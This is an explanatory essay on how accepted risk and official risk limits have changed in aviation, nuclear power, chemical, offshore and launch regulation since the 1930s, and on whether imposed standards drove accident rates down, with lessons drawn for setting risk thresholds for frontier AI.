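# Regulatory standards and falling risk tolerance in safety-critical industries, and what carries over to AI

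## What it means for accepted risk to fall

In safety-critical industries, such as nuclear power, commercial aviation, offshore oil and mining, a single failure can kill people or do lasting damage. These industries now accept a much lower chance of a serious accident than they once did. Competing explanations for the change include government standards, better engineering, rising wealth, commercial pressure and the lessons of past accidents. Which explanation is right matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) because developers there still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) drew on the practice of older industries and noted that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

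Worldwide, about one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with about one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. The risk of death per boarding therefore fell by a factor of roughly 39. Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra, a former graduate student there, calculated both figures. MIT News' *Study*, an account of their 2024 paper, also gives the rates for the periods in between.

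| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 7.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The risk fell by about 7 percent a year, enough to halve it every decade. These figures measure what happened to passengers, not how much risk anyone was willing to accept.

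### Tolerance, limits and achieved risk

Risk tolerance is how much risk a society, regulator or company is willing to bear for a given benefit. A risk limit, which many authors call a risk threshold, is a stated likelihood of a stated harm above which an activity may not go ahead without changes. Achieved risk is the actual rate of harm, or the best estimate of it. Authors use these terms loosely, and Koessler and colleagues list "risk tolerances" among the other names for limits. The distinction is still useful because each can change without the others.

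In 1988 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, published guidance that failures which would bring an airliner down should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues still cited that number in 2024, even though the achieved risk per boarding had fallen more than tenfold between 1988–1997 and 2018–2022. Conversely, if the FAA tightened the number to a level that every new airliner already meets, the limit would fall but passengers would be no safer. Tolerance can also change on its own. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, and more than 60 people died. Jason Ma (2025) reported in *An ‘aerial version of Moore’s Law’ has dramatically improved safety* that the aviation safety professor Anthony Brickhouse expected improvements because the whole world was paying attention. Such public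 alarm can come well before any rule changes.

A target is weaker than a limit because nobody has to stop flying when the industry misses it. In the late 1990s, the FAA set a target that by 2007 the death rate among passengers on scheduled US flights should be 80 percent lower than in 1994–96. Barnett (2019) compared the outcome with this target and found that death risk per boarding in 2007–15 was 98 percent lower. The remaining risk was about a tenth of what the target allowed, but this comparison doesn't show whether the target contributed to the decline.

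People may be "willing to bear" a risk because they find it acceptable or only because they tolerate it. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, drew this distinction in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Frank Layfield, who chaired the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, had recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. People who find a risk acceptable are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect it to be reduced further where possible. British safety law backs that expectation with a duty to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). So a tolerable risk, in HSE's sense, ought to keep falling even if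 nobody's attitude changes.

### Reading very small numbers

Risk analysts write small probabilities as powers of ten. One in ten million, for example, is 10⁻⁷. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10⁻⁵ is a hundred times as large as 10⁻⁷. According to *Risk within reason*, an article on how people make decisions about danger, individuals have great difficulty telling those two probabilities apart, and even scientists may not appreciate how much more there is to gain from tackling the larger one. HSE compares a one-in-a-million chance to picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains.

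The same document lists some yearly risks of death for comparison. The risk was about 1 in 100 for someone who climbed rock solo for five hours every weekend, and about 1 in 1,000 for high-risk groups of workers in industries such as mining. Gas fires and explosions at home killed about 1 person in a million, and lightning killed 1 in 10 million. A British man of 40 had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of dying within the year from any cause.

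These numbers are meaningless without their units. Aircraft engineers count risk per flight-hour, nuclear engineers per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and workplace regulators per person per year. Converting between units can make the same risk seem much larger or smaller. Someone who boards 20 flights a year at the 2018–2022 world average risk per flight has a yearly risk of about 1 in 685,000. If a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, 400 such reactors would have one about every 25 years on average.

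The choice of unit also affects how much safer an industry appears to have become. Barnett prefers deaths per boarding to older measures such as deaths per billion passenger miles. Barnett (2019), in *World Airline Safety*, explains it as the chance that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass did not survive the flight. Deaths per mile would fall if trips got longer, even if no trip became safer. Even two sensible units can disagree. On Barnett's figures for US airlines, passengers' death risk per flight fell from 1 in 2.9 million in 1994–96 to 1 in 56.1 million in 2007–15, about nineteenfold. Between the same periods, the risk per boarding fell from 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 127.2 million, about fifty-eightfold. Counting by boardings gives a crash with 200 people aboard much more weight than a crash with 20.

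Measured risk also depends on which deaths are counted. The airline series includes deaths from accidents and deliberate attacks, but not from Covid-19 caught on board. Barnett and Reig Torra separately estimated that infections on board led to around 4,760 deaths worldwide from March 2020 to December 2022, most of them probably among people who never boarded the plane.

As achieved risk falls, it gets harder to measure. In the two groups of countries with the best safety records, 153 passengers died in 2018–2022, according to MIT News, and 123 of them died in a single China Eastern crash. Without that crash, the death rate for those countries would have been about a fifth as high.

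### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person comes to harm. Societal risk concerns the chance of many people coming to harm at once. Suppose two chemical plants each stand beside a town of 10,000 people. Small accidents at one plant kill one resident a year on average. The other plant usually kills nobody, but about once in a thousand years a single accident there kills 1,000 residents. Every resident of either town runs the same yearly risk, 1 in 10,000, but few people would regard the two plants as equally dangerous.

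Regulators treat the two kinds of risk separately for this reason. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, has one diagram for individual risk and another for societal risk. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that society may want a hazard controlled because of how the public reacts to major disasters or to threats they do not understand. The worst accident HSE could point to in post-war Western Europe was the overtopping of an Italian dam in 1963, which killed more than 2,000 people.

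One kind of risk can fall without the other. An industry that replaces many small plants with a few very large ones may lower the risk to each neighbour while making the worst possible accident worse. The distinction matters for AI because the harms that Koessler and colleagues have in mind, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or terrorists acquiring biological weapons, could affect many people at once.

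### Why a limit may come down

If a regulator halves the limit on dust in a mine's air, nobody can tell why from the new number alone.

Perhaps miners or voters will no longer tolerate the old risk for the same benefit, even though the dust is no more dangerous than everyone thought and ventilation costs the same as before. Rising wealth can cause this change, because people with more money can afford to give up more of it for safety.

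Regulators may tighten a limit because the hazard turned out to be worse than anyone thought, even though their tolerance for risk hasn't changed. If researchers discover that each unit of dust kills twice as many miners as they had believed, halving the dust brings the risk of death back to the level people thought they were accepting.

Or perhaps reducing the risk has become cheaper. A new fan clears the air at little cost, so the regulator now requires it. At the old price, the regulator would have left the limit alone.

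Risk tolerance falls, in the strict sense, only when people become less willing to bear a known risk for the same benefit. Regulators often lower a limit for several reasons at once, so a lower limit is some evidence of falling tolerance, but weaker than it looks. To interpret it, one has to know what the regulator believed about the hazard and the cost of reducing it.

### Starr's question

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr asked what became the field's standard question, "How safe is safe enough?" He proposed to answer it by studying the risks people already bear. He argued that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics should reflect which risks it will accept. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences.

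The method rests on two assumptions, which Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote from Starr's paper. One is that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns. The other is that the preferences in those records last long enough to predict future ones. Starr drew three findings from the data:

- People accept risks they choose, such as skiing, at levels roughly 1,000 times those of risks that others impose on them.
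- The risk of death from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for judging other risks.
- Acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, R ∝ B³, so that people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen reran the analysis on Starr's own data, and not much of the mathematics held up. Part of the evidence for the third power came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Because miners would also be paid for perfectly safe work, Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2.00 an hour from their wages. The relation between risk and the extra pay was then close to a straight line. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For imposed risks, Starr had only four data points. One of them, natural hazards, had no measured benefit, and the other three gave roughly a sixth power. The fitted lines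 for voluntary and imposed risks cross, so the data do not support a fixed ratio of 1,000 between them.

The inputs were also uncertain. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Under a third-power law, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk by a factor of a thousand. Starr's evidence for the disease yardstick was that more people travelled by car as driving got safer, until the risk levelled off near that of disease. Otway and Cohen pointed out that real disposable income had grown about fourfold while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, so more people may have travelled by car simply because they could afford to.

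Starr attached caveats to these relationships, and Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure seem to matter. HSE likewise holds that people want imposed risks to be very low compared with those they choose to take. A more basic problem with using Starr's method to explain a fall over time is that it infers how much risk people tolerate from how much risk they actually faced. Applied to the airline figures, it would imply that the world's tolerance for deaths in the air had fallen by a factor of 39, even if the whole improvement had come from cheaper and better equipment. Otway and Cohen come close to this objection when they observe that accident statistics record actual levels of risk but not how people perceived the risks and benefits at the time.

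### Rival causes and how to test them

Barnett and Reig Torra's paper mainly measures the fall in airline deaths. When asked about causes, Barnett named collision avoidance systems, extensive training, and rigorous work by organisations such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Most people would probably give a similar list, and it draws on all three of the main rival explanations. The first is that governments imposed standards and companies had to comply. The second is that engineering improved and societies grew richer, so safety got cheaper and customers could demand more of it. The third is that accidents exposed faults and industries shared the lessons.

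Comparing countries does not settle what made flying safer. MIT News reports that the countries with the worst safety records had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding in 2018–2022 as those with the best. But Barnett and Reig Torra grouped the countries by safety record, so some gap was bound to appear, and safer countries may well differ from the others in wealth, regulation and training at once. The causes also affect one another. A crash may lead a government to require a device that engineers had already built and richer airlines had already bought.

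Still, the explanations differ in some of their predictions, including the order of events. If most companies had reached a given level of safety before the law required it, the law is unlikely to have caused that improvement, although companies sometimes act early because they expect a rule.

What happens after a government imposes a rule is more informative, if there is something to compare it with. With risk already falling by 7 percent a year, a rule with no effect would appear to cut deaths by about 30 percent within five years. Useful studies therefore compare companies or places under a new rule with similar ones outside it, or measure a break from the earlier trend.

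It also matters whether anyone can check that an industry meets its limit. Inspectors can count deaths per million boardings, but they can't observe a reactor long enough to confirm that its yearly chance of disaster is one in a million, so they must rely on calculations. If those calculations are unreliable, a very strict limit may still help by forcing engineers to search for weaknesses, but the number is a poor guide to how safe the plant is.

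## How official risk limits have changed since the 1930s

Specialists published limits on radiation exposure in the 1930s, about fifty years before governments set numerical limits on the risk from reactor accidents or from living beside a chemical plant. Most limits have since fallen, but some have not changed and a few have risen. The effect of a limit depends as much on which installations it covers as on how strict it is. A limit that covers only new installations is less demanding for an industry than one that also covers existing ones, because changing a design costs less than modifying a working plant.

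### Radiation limits before 1990

The first radiation limits were based on the exposures of people who seemed unharmed. *Protection Standards* (Inkret, Meinhold and Taschner, 1995) describes how an early X-ray investigator estimated the dose rates in shielded rooms. Nobody who worked there had shown signs of injury, so he judged the rates acceptable and then divided them by ten to be safe.

In 1934 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) set a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.2 roentgen a day. The ICRP is an independent body of specialists with no legal powers, but many governments follow its advice. Its American counterpart halved the limit to 0.1 roentgen a day in 1936. According to the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine*, the American limit stayed in force through the Second World War and applied to Manhattan Project workers. A roentgen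 measures how strongly radiation ionises air. For X-rays it is roughly equal to a rem, the later American unit for dose to the body, so someone working five days a week at the 1934 limit would have received about 50 rem a year.

In 1954 the American committee replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose". The new term dropped the suggestion that the dose was harmless and allowed for some harm that an authority had decided to permit. By then the American limit was 0.3 rem a week, or about 15 rem a year. By the end of the 1950s ICRP was recommending an average of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.5 rem for members of the public. It also asked employers to keep doses "as low as practicable" below those limits, which later became "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), a principle similar to Britain's ALARP.

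The radiation limit for workers fell about tenfold in 25 years, mostly because scientists learned that radiation was more harmful than they had thought. Meinhold, in *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, traces the aim of protection from preventing skin burns, to preventing heritable damage, to limiting cancer. Burns appear only above a certain dose, but geneticists in the 1950s knew of no such threshold for inherited mutations, so a limit that prevented every visible injury was no longer enough.

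ICRP based its 1977 recommendations on a distinction between two kinds of radiation effect. Some effects, such as skin damage, occur only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents them. Others, chiefly cancer, occur at random, and a higher dose makes them more likely but no more severe. For the random effects, ICRP assumed that risk rises in proportion to dose, down to zero. Under this assumption, called the linear no-threshold model, any limit above zero leaves some risk, and someone has to decide how much is tolerable.

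ICRP kept the worker limit at 5 rem a year in 1977. In 1985 it lowered the main limit for the public from 0.5 to 0.1 rem a year, though it had advised in 1977 that a person's lifetime average should stay near the lower figure. In 1990 it cut the worker limit to 2 rem a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 5 in any one year. These are still the main limits in ICRP's recommendations.

### What explains the 1990 cut

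Between 1977 and 1990, ICRP roughly tripled its estimate of a worker's risk of fatal cancer from radiation, from about 1.25 in 10,000 for each rem received to about 4 in 10,000. The main evidence came from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Researchers had recalculated the survivors' doses and followed them for longer, and more of them had developed cancer than earlier projections implied. The 1990 estimate was higher even though ICRP had halved the risk per rem seen at high doses to allow for weaker effects at low doses.

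Multiplying the limit by the risk per rem gives the yearly risk that ICRP was prepared to allow at the limit:

- 1977: 5 rem × 1.25 in 10,000 = about 1 in 1,600
- 1990, had the limit stayed put: 5 rem × 4 in 10,000 = 1 in 500
- 1990, with the new limit: 2 rem × 4 in 10,000 = 1 in 1,250

On this arithmetic, the new risk estimate accounts for the entire cut in the limit. The estimated risk per rem rose by a factor of 3.2, but the limit fell by a factor of only 2.5, so a worker at the new limit ran a slightly higher estimated risk than ICRP had thought it was allowing in 1977. To keep the estimated risk at the 1977 level, ICRP would have had to set the limit at about 1.6 rem.

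The calculation is cruder than ICRP's own reasoning, which also considered non-fatal cancers, inherited harm and years of life lost. But it makes it unlikely that the commission had become less willing to expose workers to a known risk. A similar calculation for the public limit gives much the same result. The old limit of 0.5 rem carried a yearly risk of about 1 in 16,000 under the 1977 estimate. The new limit of 0.1 rem carried a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000 under the 1990 estimate for the general population (about 5 in 10,000 per rem). The estimated risk at the limit therefore fell by only a fifth, although the dose limit was cut fivefold.

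### Reactor accidents

Dose limits govern routine exposure. For accidents, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first adopted numerical goals in 1986, after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led the public to ask how safe reactors were supposed to be. The NRC declared that nuclear power should add no significant risk to the life or health of people nearby, and it defined "significant" with two thresholds. For people living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of their risk of death from all other accidents. For people in a wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of their cancer risk from all other causes.

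*Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper* (Markley, 2001) circulated an industry paper that converts these percentages into rates. About 35 in 100,000 Americans were dying in accidents each year, so the goal for people within a mile of a plant came to 0.035 per 100,000, or about 1 in 2.9 million. The cancer goal, for people within ten miles, came to 0.22 per 100,000, or about 1 in 450,000. Because the NRC wrote the goals as fractions of background risk, they change automatically when that risk changes. A fall in deaths from road and household accidents, for example, tightens the accident goal for reactors, and a rise loosens it.

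The goals cover every plant, old or new, but a plant does not break the law by missing one, because the goals are policy aims for judging whether the NRC's rules are adequate.

Estimating deaths miles from a reactor involves long chains of assumptions, so regulators usually use a simpler measure called core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. Analysts calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which combines the failure rates of parts and people along every accident path they can identify. *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (Dingbaum, 2006) notes that CDF can be used to compare risk between reactors, within the limits of each model's uncertainty.

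In 1990 the NRC endorsed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year as a benchmark subordinate to the safety goals. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, had already named this figure for existing plants in 1988. It set a target of 1 in 100,000 for future plants, reasoning that designers who applied all its safety principles from the start should be able to reach it.

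The experts published both figures in the same document, accepting ten times as much risk at an old plant as at a new one producing the same electricity. The difference therefore cannot reflect a fall in their tolerance over time. It more likely reflects cost, because engineers can add a separate backup cooling system to a design far more cheaply than to a finished plant.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Norway

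Britain's risk limits have barely changed since 1988. In its document on tolerability that year, HSE set the highest tolerable risk of death for a worker at about 1 in 1,000 per year, close to the risk that groups such as miners already faced. For members of the public living near a large industrial plant, it set the limit at 1 in 10,000. It regarded a risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, with the ALARP duty applying between that level and the limits. HSE gave new nuclear power stations a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for risk to the public. It kept the three main figures in 2001, when it set out its general approach for all industries. They are guidelines for regulators' judgment and apply to both existing and new sites.

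HSE based its limit for workers on the risks already present in the most dangerous trades, so the limit could not have forced much change when it was published. Any pressure from the British system comes from the duty to reduce risk even when it is already below the limit, so regulators can ask for further reductions while the limit stays the same for decades.

The Dutch government lowered a risk limit in a 1989 policy document. It reasoned that children in their early teens have the lowest death rate of any age group, about 1 in 10,000 a year, and that a hazardous site should add no more than one percent to that rate. The resulting limit was a 1 in a million chance of death per year, calculated for someone who stays in one spot near the site all year. It applied to new situations, such as a new plant or new houses beside an existing plant. The limit for existing situations was 1 in 100,000.

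In 2000 a fireworks depot in the middle of Enschede exploded and killed 23 people. A 2004 decree then made the individual limit legally binding for homes and other vulnerable buildings. Authorities had to deal with existing cases above 1 in 100,000 within a few years and bring the rest down to 1 in a million by 2010. The societal criterion, however, had become only a guide value by the time of the decree, and local authorities could exceed it if they gave reasons. Under the 1989 document, accidents that kill ten people were tolerable at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, and accidents that kill a hundred at a hundredth of that rate.

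Norway set a risk limit for offshore platforms in 1981, a year after the *Alexander L. Kielland*, a floating platform that housed workers, capsized in the North Sea, killing 123 people. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's guidelines for assessing new platform concepts required designers to keep certain safety functions, such as escape routes and a safe refuge, working through foreseeable accidents. Designers could disregard a type of accident only if the chance of its disabling one of those functions was below about 1 in 10,000 per year.

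In 1990 the Norwegian directorate stopped setting a limit itself and required oil companies to define their own acceptance criteria. Regulations in the early 2000s restored the figure of 1 in 10,000. The main change was therefore in who set the limit, since the official number stayed the same.

### Aircraft collisions

Air traffic planners use a limit on collision risk to decide how far apart aircraft must fly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, calls this limit a target level of safety. Planners estimate how often aircraft stray from their assigned paths, calculate the resulting collision risk, and accept a closer spacing only if the risk stays under the target. They do this separately for collisions caused by a loss of vertical, sideways or lengthwise spacing.

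ICAO's older target was 20 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours in each of these dimensions (2 × 10⁻⁸). For en-route systems introduced after 2000, the target is 5 per billion (5 × 10⁻⁹). Existing systems did not have to meet the new target.

The stricter value seems to have come largely from extrapolation. Specialists projected the falling rate of fatal airline accidents into the new century, then allotted collisions a small share of the expected total. If so, the new target reflected a forecast that flying would keep getting safer and a wish for collision risk to keep pace. Using the target as evidence that ICAO's standards caused the decline in accidents would then be circular, because the target was derived from that decline. The target would not be independent evidence of changing attitudes either, because a planner whose risk tolerance had not changed, but who wanted collisions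 to remain a small part of the total, would have arrived at a similar figure.

### A looser limit for rocket launches

In 2016 the FAA, which also licenses commercial space launches, changed its limit on the risk a launch poses to the public. The limit applies to expected casualties, the average number of people on the ground who would be killed or seriously injured per launch. The old rule set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each 30 casualties per million launches. The new rule sets a single limit of 100 casualties per million launches for all three combined.

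A rocket that reached all three of the old limits had a total risk of 90 in a million, so the change made little difference for it. But for many launches, most of the danger comes from debris, and these launches can now pose more than three times the risk that the old rule allowed. The FAA argued that the calculations were too uncertain to support more than one significant figure, and it had already been granting waivers to operators who exceeded the old limit. The agency left the limit for any individual at 1 in a million per launch.

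The FAA raised its risk limit for launches without claiming that the hazard was smaller than it had thought. Launch companies had found the old limit awkward to meet, and the agency decided that preventing the extra risk was not worth the trouble.

### American radiation rules since 1991

The United States never adopted ICRP's 1990 cut for workers. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its radiation rules, in 1991, it adopted the lower public limit of 0.1 rem but kept the worker limit at 5 rem, citing its regulatory experience. The NRC describes three later decisions in the preamble to a 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff recommendation to develop a basis for a lower worker limit. In 2016 they dropped a wider revision after most commenters doubted that the safety benefits justified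 the cost. In 2021 they rejected petitions that claimed small doses were good for people and asked the agency to double the worker limit to 10 rem, raise the public limit to match it, and abandon ALARA.

Keeping the limit at 5 rem was a choice to accept a higher estimated risk. On ICRP's 1990 estimate, a worker who receives the full 5 rem has a 1 in 500 chance of a later fatal cancer, about three times the 1977 estimate for the same dose. Few workers get near the limit, partly because ALARA required employers to keep doses lower where they reasonably could.

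The government now wants to remove ALARA. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider "determinate" limits, below which an employer would have no further duty to reduce exposure. The order was part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. In July 2025, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory proposed keeping the yearly limit for workers at 5 rem and raising the limit for the public fivefold, to 0.5 rem. They argued that studies had generally not found significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025).

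The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its own proposal in July 2026, and it was more cautious than the order invited. It kept the default dose limits for workers and the public. It also kept the linear model, because it found no scientific consensus on a threshold for cancer and no alternative ready for use in regulation. The commission cited a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem. A worker limit based on that figure would be much stricter than the existing limit of 5 rem.

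What the NRC proposed to delete was ALARA. In its place would come a "graded approach", in which employers take specified extra precautions as doses climb towards the limit. Other changes would loosen the rules directly:

- Workers could exceed the annual limit under a planned extension, provided that they stayed within a limit covering several years.
- Operators could apply, case by case, for higher limits for members of the public.
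- The dose thresholds for radioactive releases from plants would rise. NRC staff told a public meeting, as ASNT (2026), the American Society for Nondestructive Testing, reported, that the 25-millirem (0.025 rem) threshold governs when operators must report releases, and that they would still have to monitor and record smaller ones.

The argument for deleting ALARA is that nobody can tell when they have done enough. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared it to a 55-mile-an-hour road on which drivers must also go "as slow as reasonably achievable". Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) also quotes Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, who thought the idea behind ALARA was fair but said that in practice it had forced companies into ever stricter measures. The NRC also says companies often spend far more to avoid a given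 dose than its guidance says the reduction is worth.

Edwin Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that employers would lose their incentive to keep up the practices that had protected people. The group's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* makes the sharper objection that the NRC is dropping ALARA while keeping the model that justifies it. If every dose carries some risk, a dose just under the limit is still worth reducing when doing so costs little. The NRC answers that at very low doses the risk may be indistinguishable from zero. About 20 percent of Americans die of solid cancers anyway, and on ICRP's 1990 figures a dose of 1 rem would add roughly 0.04 percentage points, which is very hard for any study to detect. That is a good reason to stop requiring reductions below some dose, but a weaker reason to drop the general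 duty across the whole range up to 5 rem.

The practical effect may be small at first. The NRC says existing programmes would already comply, and it estimates that the industry would save only about $9.5 million a year, though it lists other benefits it could not quantify. Nieh expects the change to mainly affect companies designing new, smaller reactors. The Energy Department, which oversees its own nuclear sites, has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

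Comments on the proposed radiation rule closed on 31 August 2026, and it was still a proposal in early December. The NRC had completed other work under the order by then. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a final rule of 3 November that speeds up contested licensing hearings.

### Which limits show lower tolerance

None of these series clearly shows lower tolerance in the strict sense, with people less willing to bear a known risk for the same benefit. The Dutch limit for existing sites comes closest. The government withdrew the tenfold allowance it had given old sites, although it had not announced that the plants were more dangerous than it had believed, and safety equipment had not suddenly become cheap. But the lower figure dated from 1989, and the explosion at Enschede may have changed officials' view of the hazard as well as their willingness to accept it.

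Several other limits were the first of their kind, so there are no earlier ones to compare them with. Governments began to publish such limits in the 1980s, perhaps because the public had become less tolerant of risk, but the numbers are not enough to confirm this.

The American radiation proposal comes closest to a rise in risk tolerance. The NRC still models the hazard the same way but would require less effort to reduce it. Its chairman cites an urgent need for electricity, partly for AI data centres, so by his account the benefit has grown. If so, the government would be accepting more risk for more benefit, which the strict definition does not count as a change in tolerance.

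| Limit | Change | Who set it, and the stated or likely reason | New installations only? | Lower tolerance in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' radiation dose, 1934 to late 1950s | About 50 to 5 rem a year | ICRP: inherited damage, later cancer | No | No, the hazard looked worse |
| Workers' radiation dose, 1990 | 5 to 2 rem a year | ICRP: higher cancer estimate | No | No |
| Public radiation dose, 1985 | 0.5 to 0.1 rem a year | ICRP: made its lifetime average the main limit | No | Slightly, at most |
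| US workers' radiation dose, 1991 onwards | Still 5 rem a year | NRC: regulatory experience | No | No |
| US reactor safety goals, 1986 | First set at 0.1% of other accident and cancer risks | NRC: no significant added risk | No, but not binding | No earlier figure |
| Core damage frequency, 1988–1990 | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year; 1 in 100,000 for future plants | NRC and international advisers: better design achievable | The stricter figure only | No |
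| UK tolerability bands, 1988 onwards | Unchanged: 1 in 1,000 for workers, 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE: risks already borne in dangerous trades | No, apart from a stricter nuclear benchmark | No |
| Dutch individual risk, 1989–2010 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million a year at existing sites | Government: at most 1% added to the lowest natural death rate | At first; existing sites by 2010 | Probably |
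| Norwegian offshore criterion, 1981 onwards | 1 in 10,000 a year, withdrawn in 1990 and later restored | Petroleum Directorate: keep safety functions working in an accident | Yes, at first | No |
| Aircraft collision, after 2000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour in each dimension | ICAO: apparently projected from accident trends | Yes | No |
| US rocket launches, 2016 | Three limits of 30 in a million to one of 100 in a million | FAA: uncertain calculations | No, each licensed launch | No, loosened |
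| US radiation duty below the limits, 2026 | ALARA to be removed (proposed) | NRC: unclear stopping point, demand for power | No, but existing programmes may continue | No, loosened |

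## The case that imposed standards drive risk down

A government standard can make people safer even if nobody's tolerance for risk has changed, because it can force companies to take precautions they would otherwise skip. People who credit standards with the fall in accidents believe companies would skip a great many precautions without standards.

One reason is that a company rarely bears the full cost of a disaster. Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would do £5 billion of damage, mostly to the neighbours, and the company that owns the plant is worth £500 million. The owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so they would bear at most a tenth of the damage. A £1 million precaution that prevents £3 million of expected damage is worthwhile for society, but it saves the owners only about £300,000. The gap is probably smaller for an airline, because frightened passengers can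 book with someone else. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* acknowledges that reputation, share price and market share can strongly influence whether companies invest in safer technology.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that buys an expensive precaution while its rivals don't must charge more or earn less, so even managers who want a safer industry may hold back. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) give an example from AI in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept, saying it wanted to avoid losing out to OpenAI. The two legal scholars concede that Google may have been too cautious before, but they object that commercial pressure settled the question without regard to the public interest.

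A binding rule raises every competitor's costs at once. HSE calls this a level playing field, so it ignores a company's size and finances when judging whether the company has done enough to reduce risk. The argument is weaker where companies compete across borders, because a national rule does not bind foreign rivals.

### Four regulated industries

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the think tank International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They find that in all four industries, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to prove that they stay within it. Companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules. Inspectors return after a plant opens or a product goes on sale, and in most cases the authorities can take away a company's permission to operate. AI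 developers, by contrast, mostly set their own limits and choose their own tests.

The four industries differ in how they define acceptable risk. Drug regulators in Denmark and Japan weigh a medicine's benefits against its harms, so they may approve a dangerous drug for a deadly disease. Britain's nuclear regulator relies mainly on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and judges each site individually. Behrens and Özcan probably overstate how much the American nuclear system depends on numbers. They describe a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 as something operators must demonstrate, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted it as a benchmark for its safety goals.

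The comparison describes mature regulation well, but it is weak evidence that regulation made these industries safe. Behrens and Özcan picked industries with well-developed systems for managing risk, and they had no unregulated industry to compare them with. Their main example of failed self-regulation comes from finance, where American regulators trusted banks to manage their own risks before the 2008 crisis. Measured effects of particular rules on deaths and injuries are better evidence. The comparison does offer a set of mechanisms, some of which reduce risk much more than others.

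### Fixed limits and required devices

The simplest standard is a number that companies may not exceed, such as the maximum pesticide residue in food. An inspector can test a sample, and the regulator acts if the result is above the limit. Where nobody can measure the risk directly, as with the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic aircraft failures, the manufacturer must submit calculations for the regulator to judge.

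A fixed limit mainly affects the worst performers. A company that already complies gains nothing under the rule by reducing risk further, so once every company complies, risk stops falling in response to the rule until someone lowers the limit.

Governments can also require a particular device, such as a guard on a machine or a warning system in a cockpit. The company must fit the device by a deadline and only has to show that it is there and works. Such rules are easy to enforce because nobody needs to estimate a probability. But a rule that names a device may stay in force after the technology is obsolete, and it may apply in places where the device does harm.

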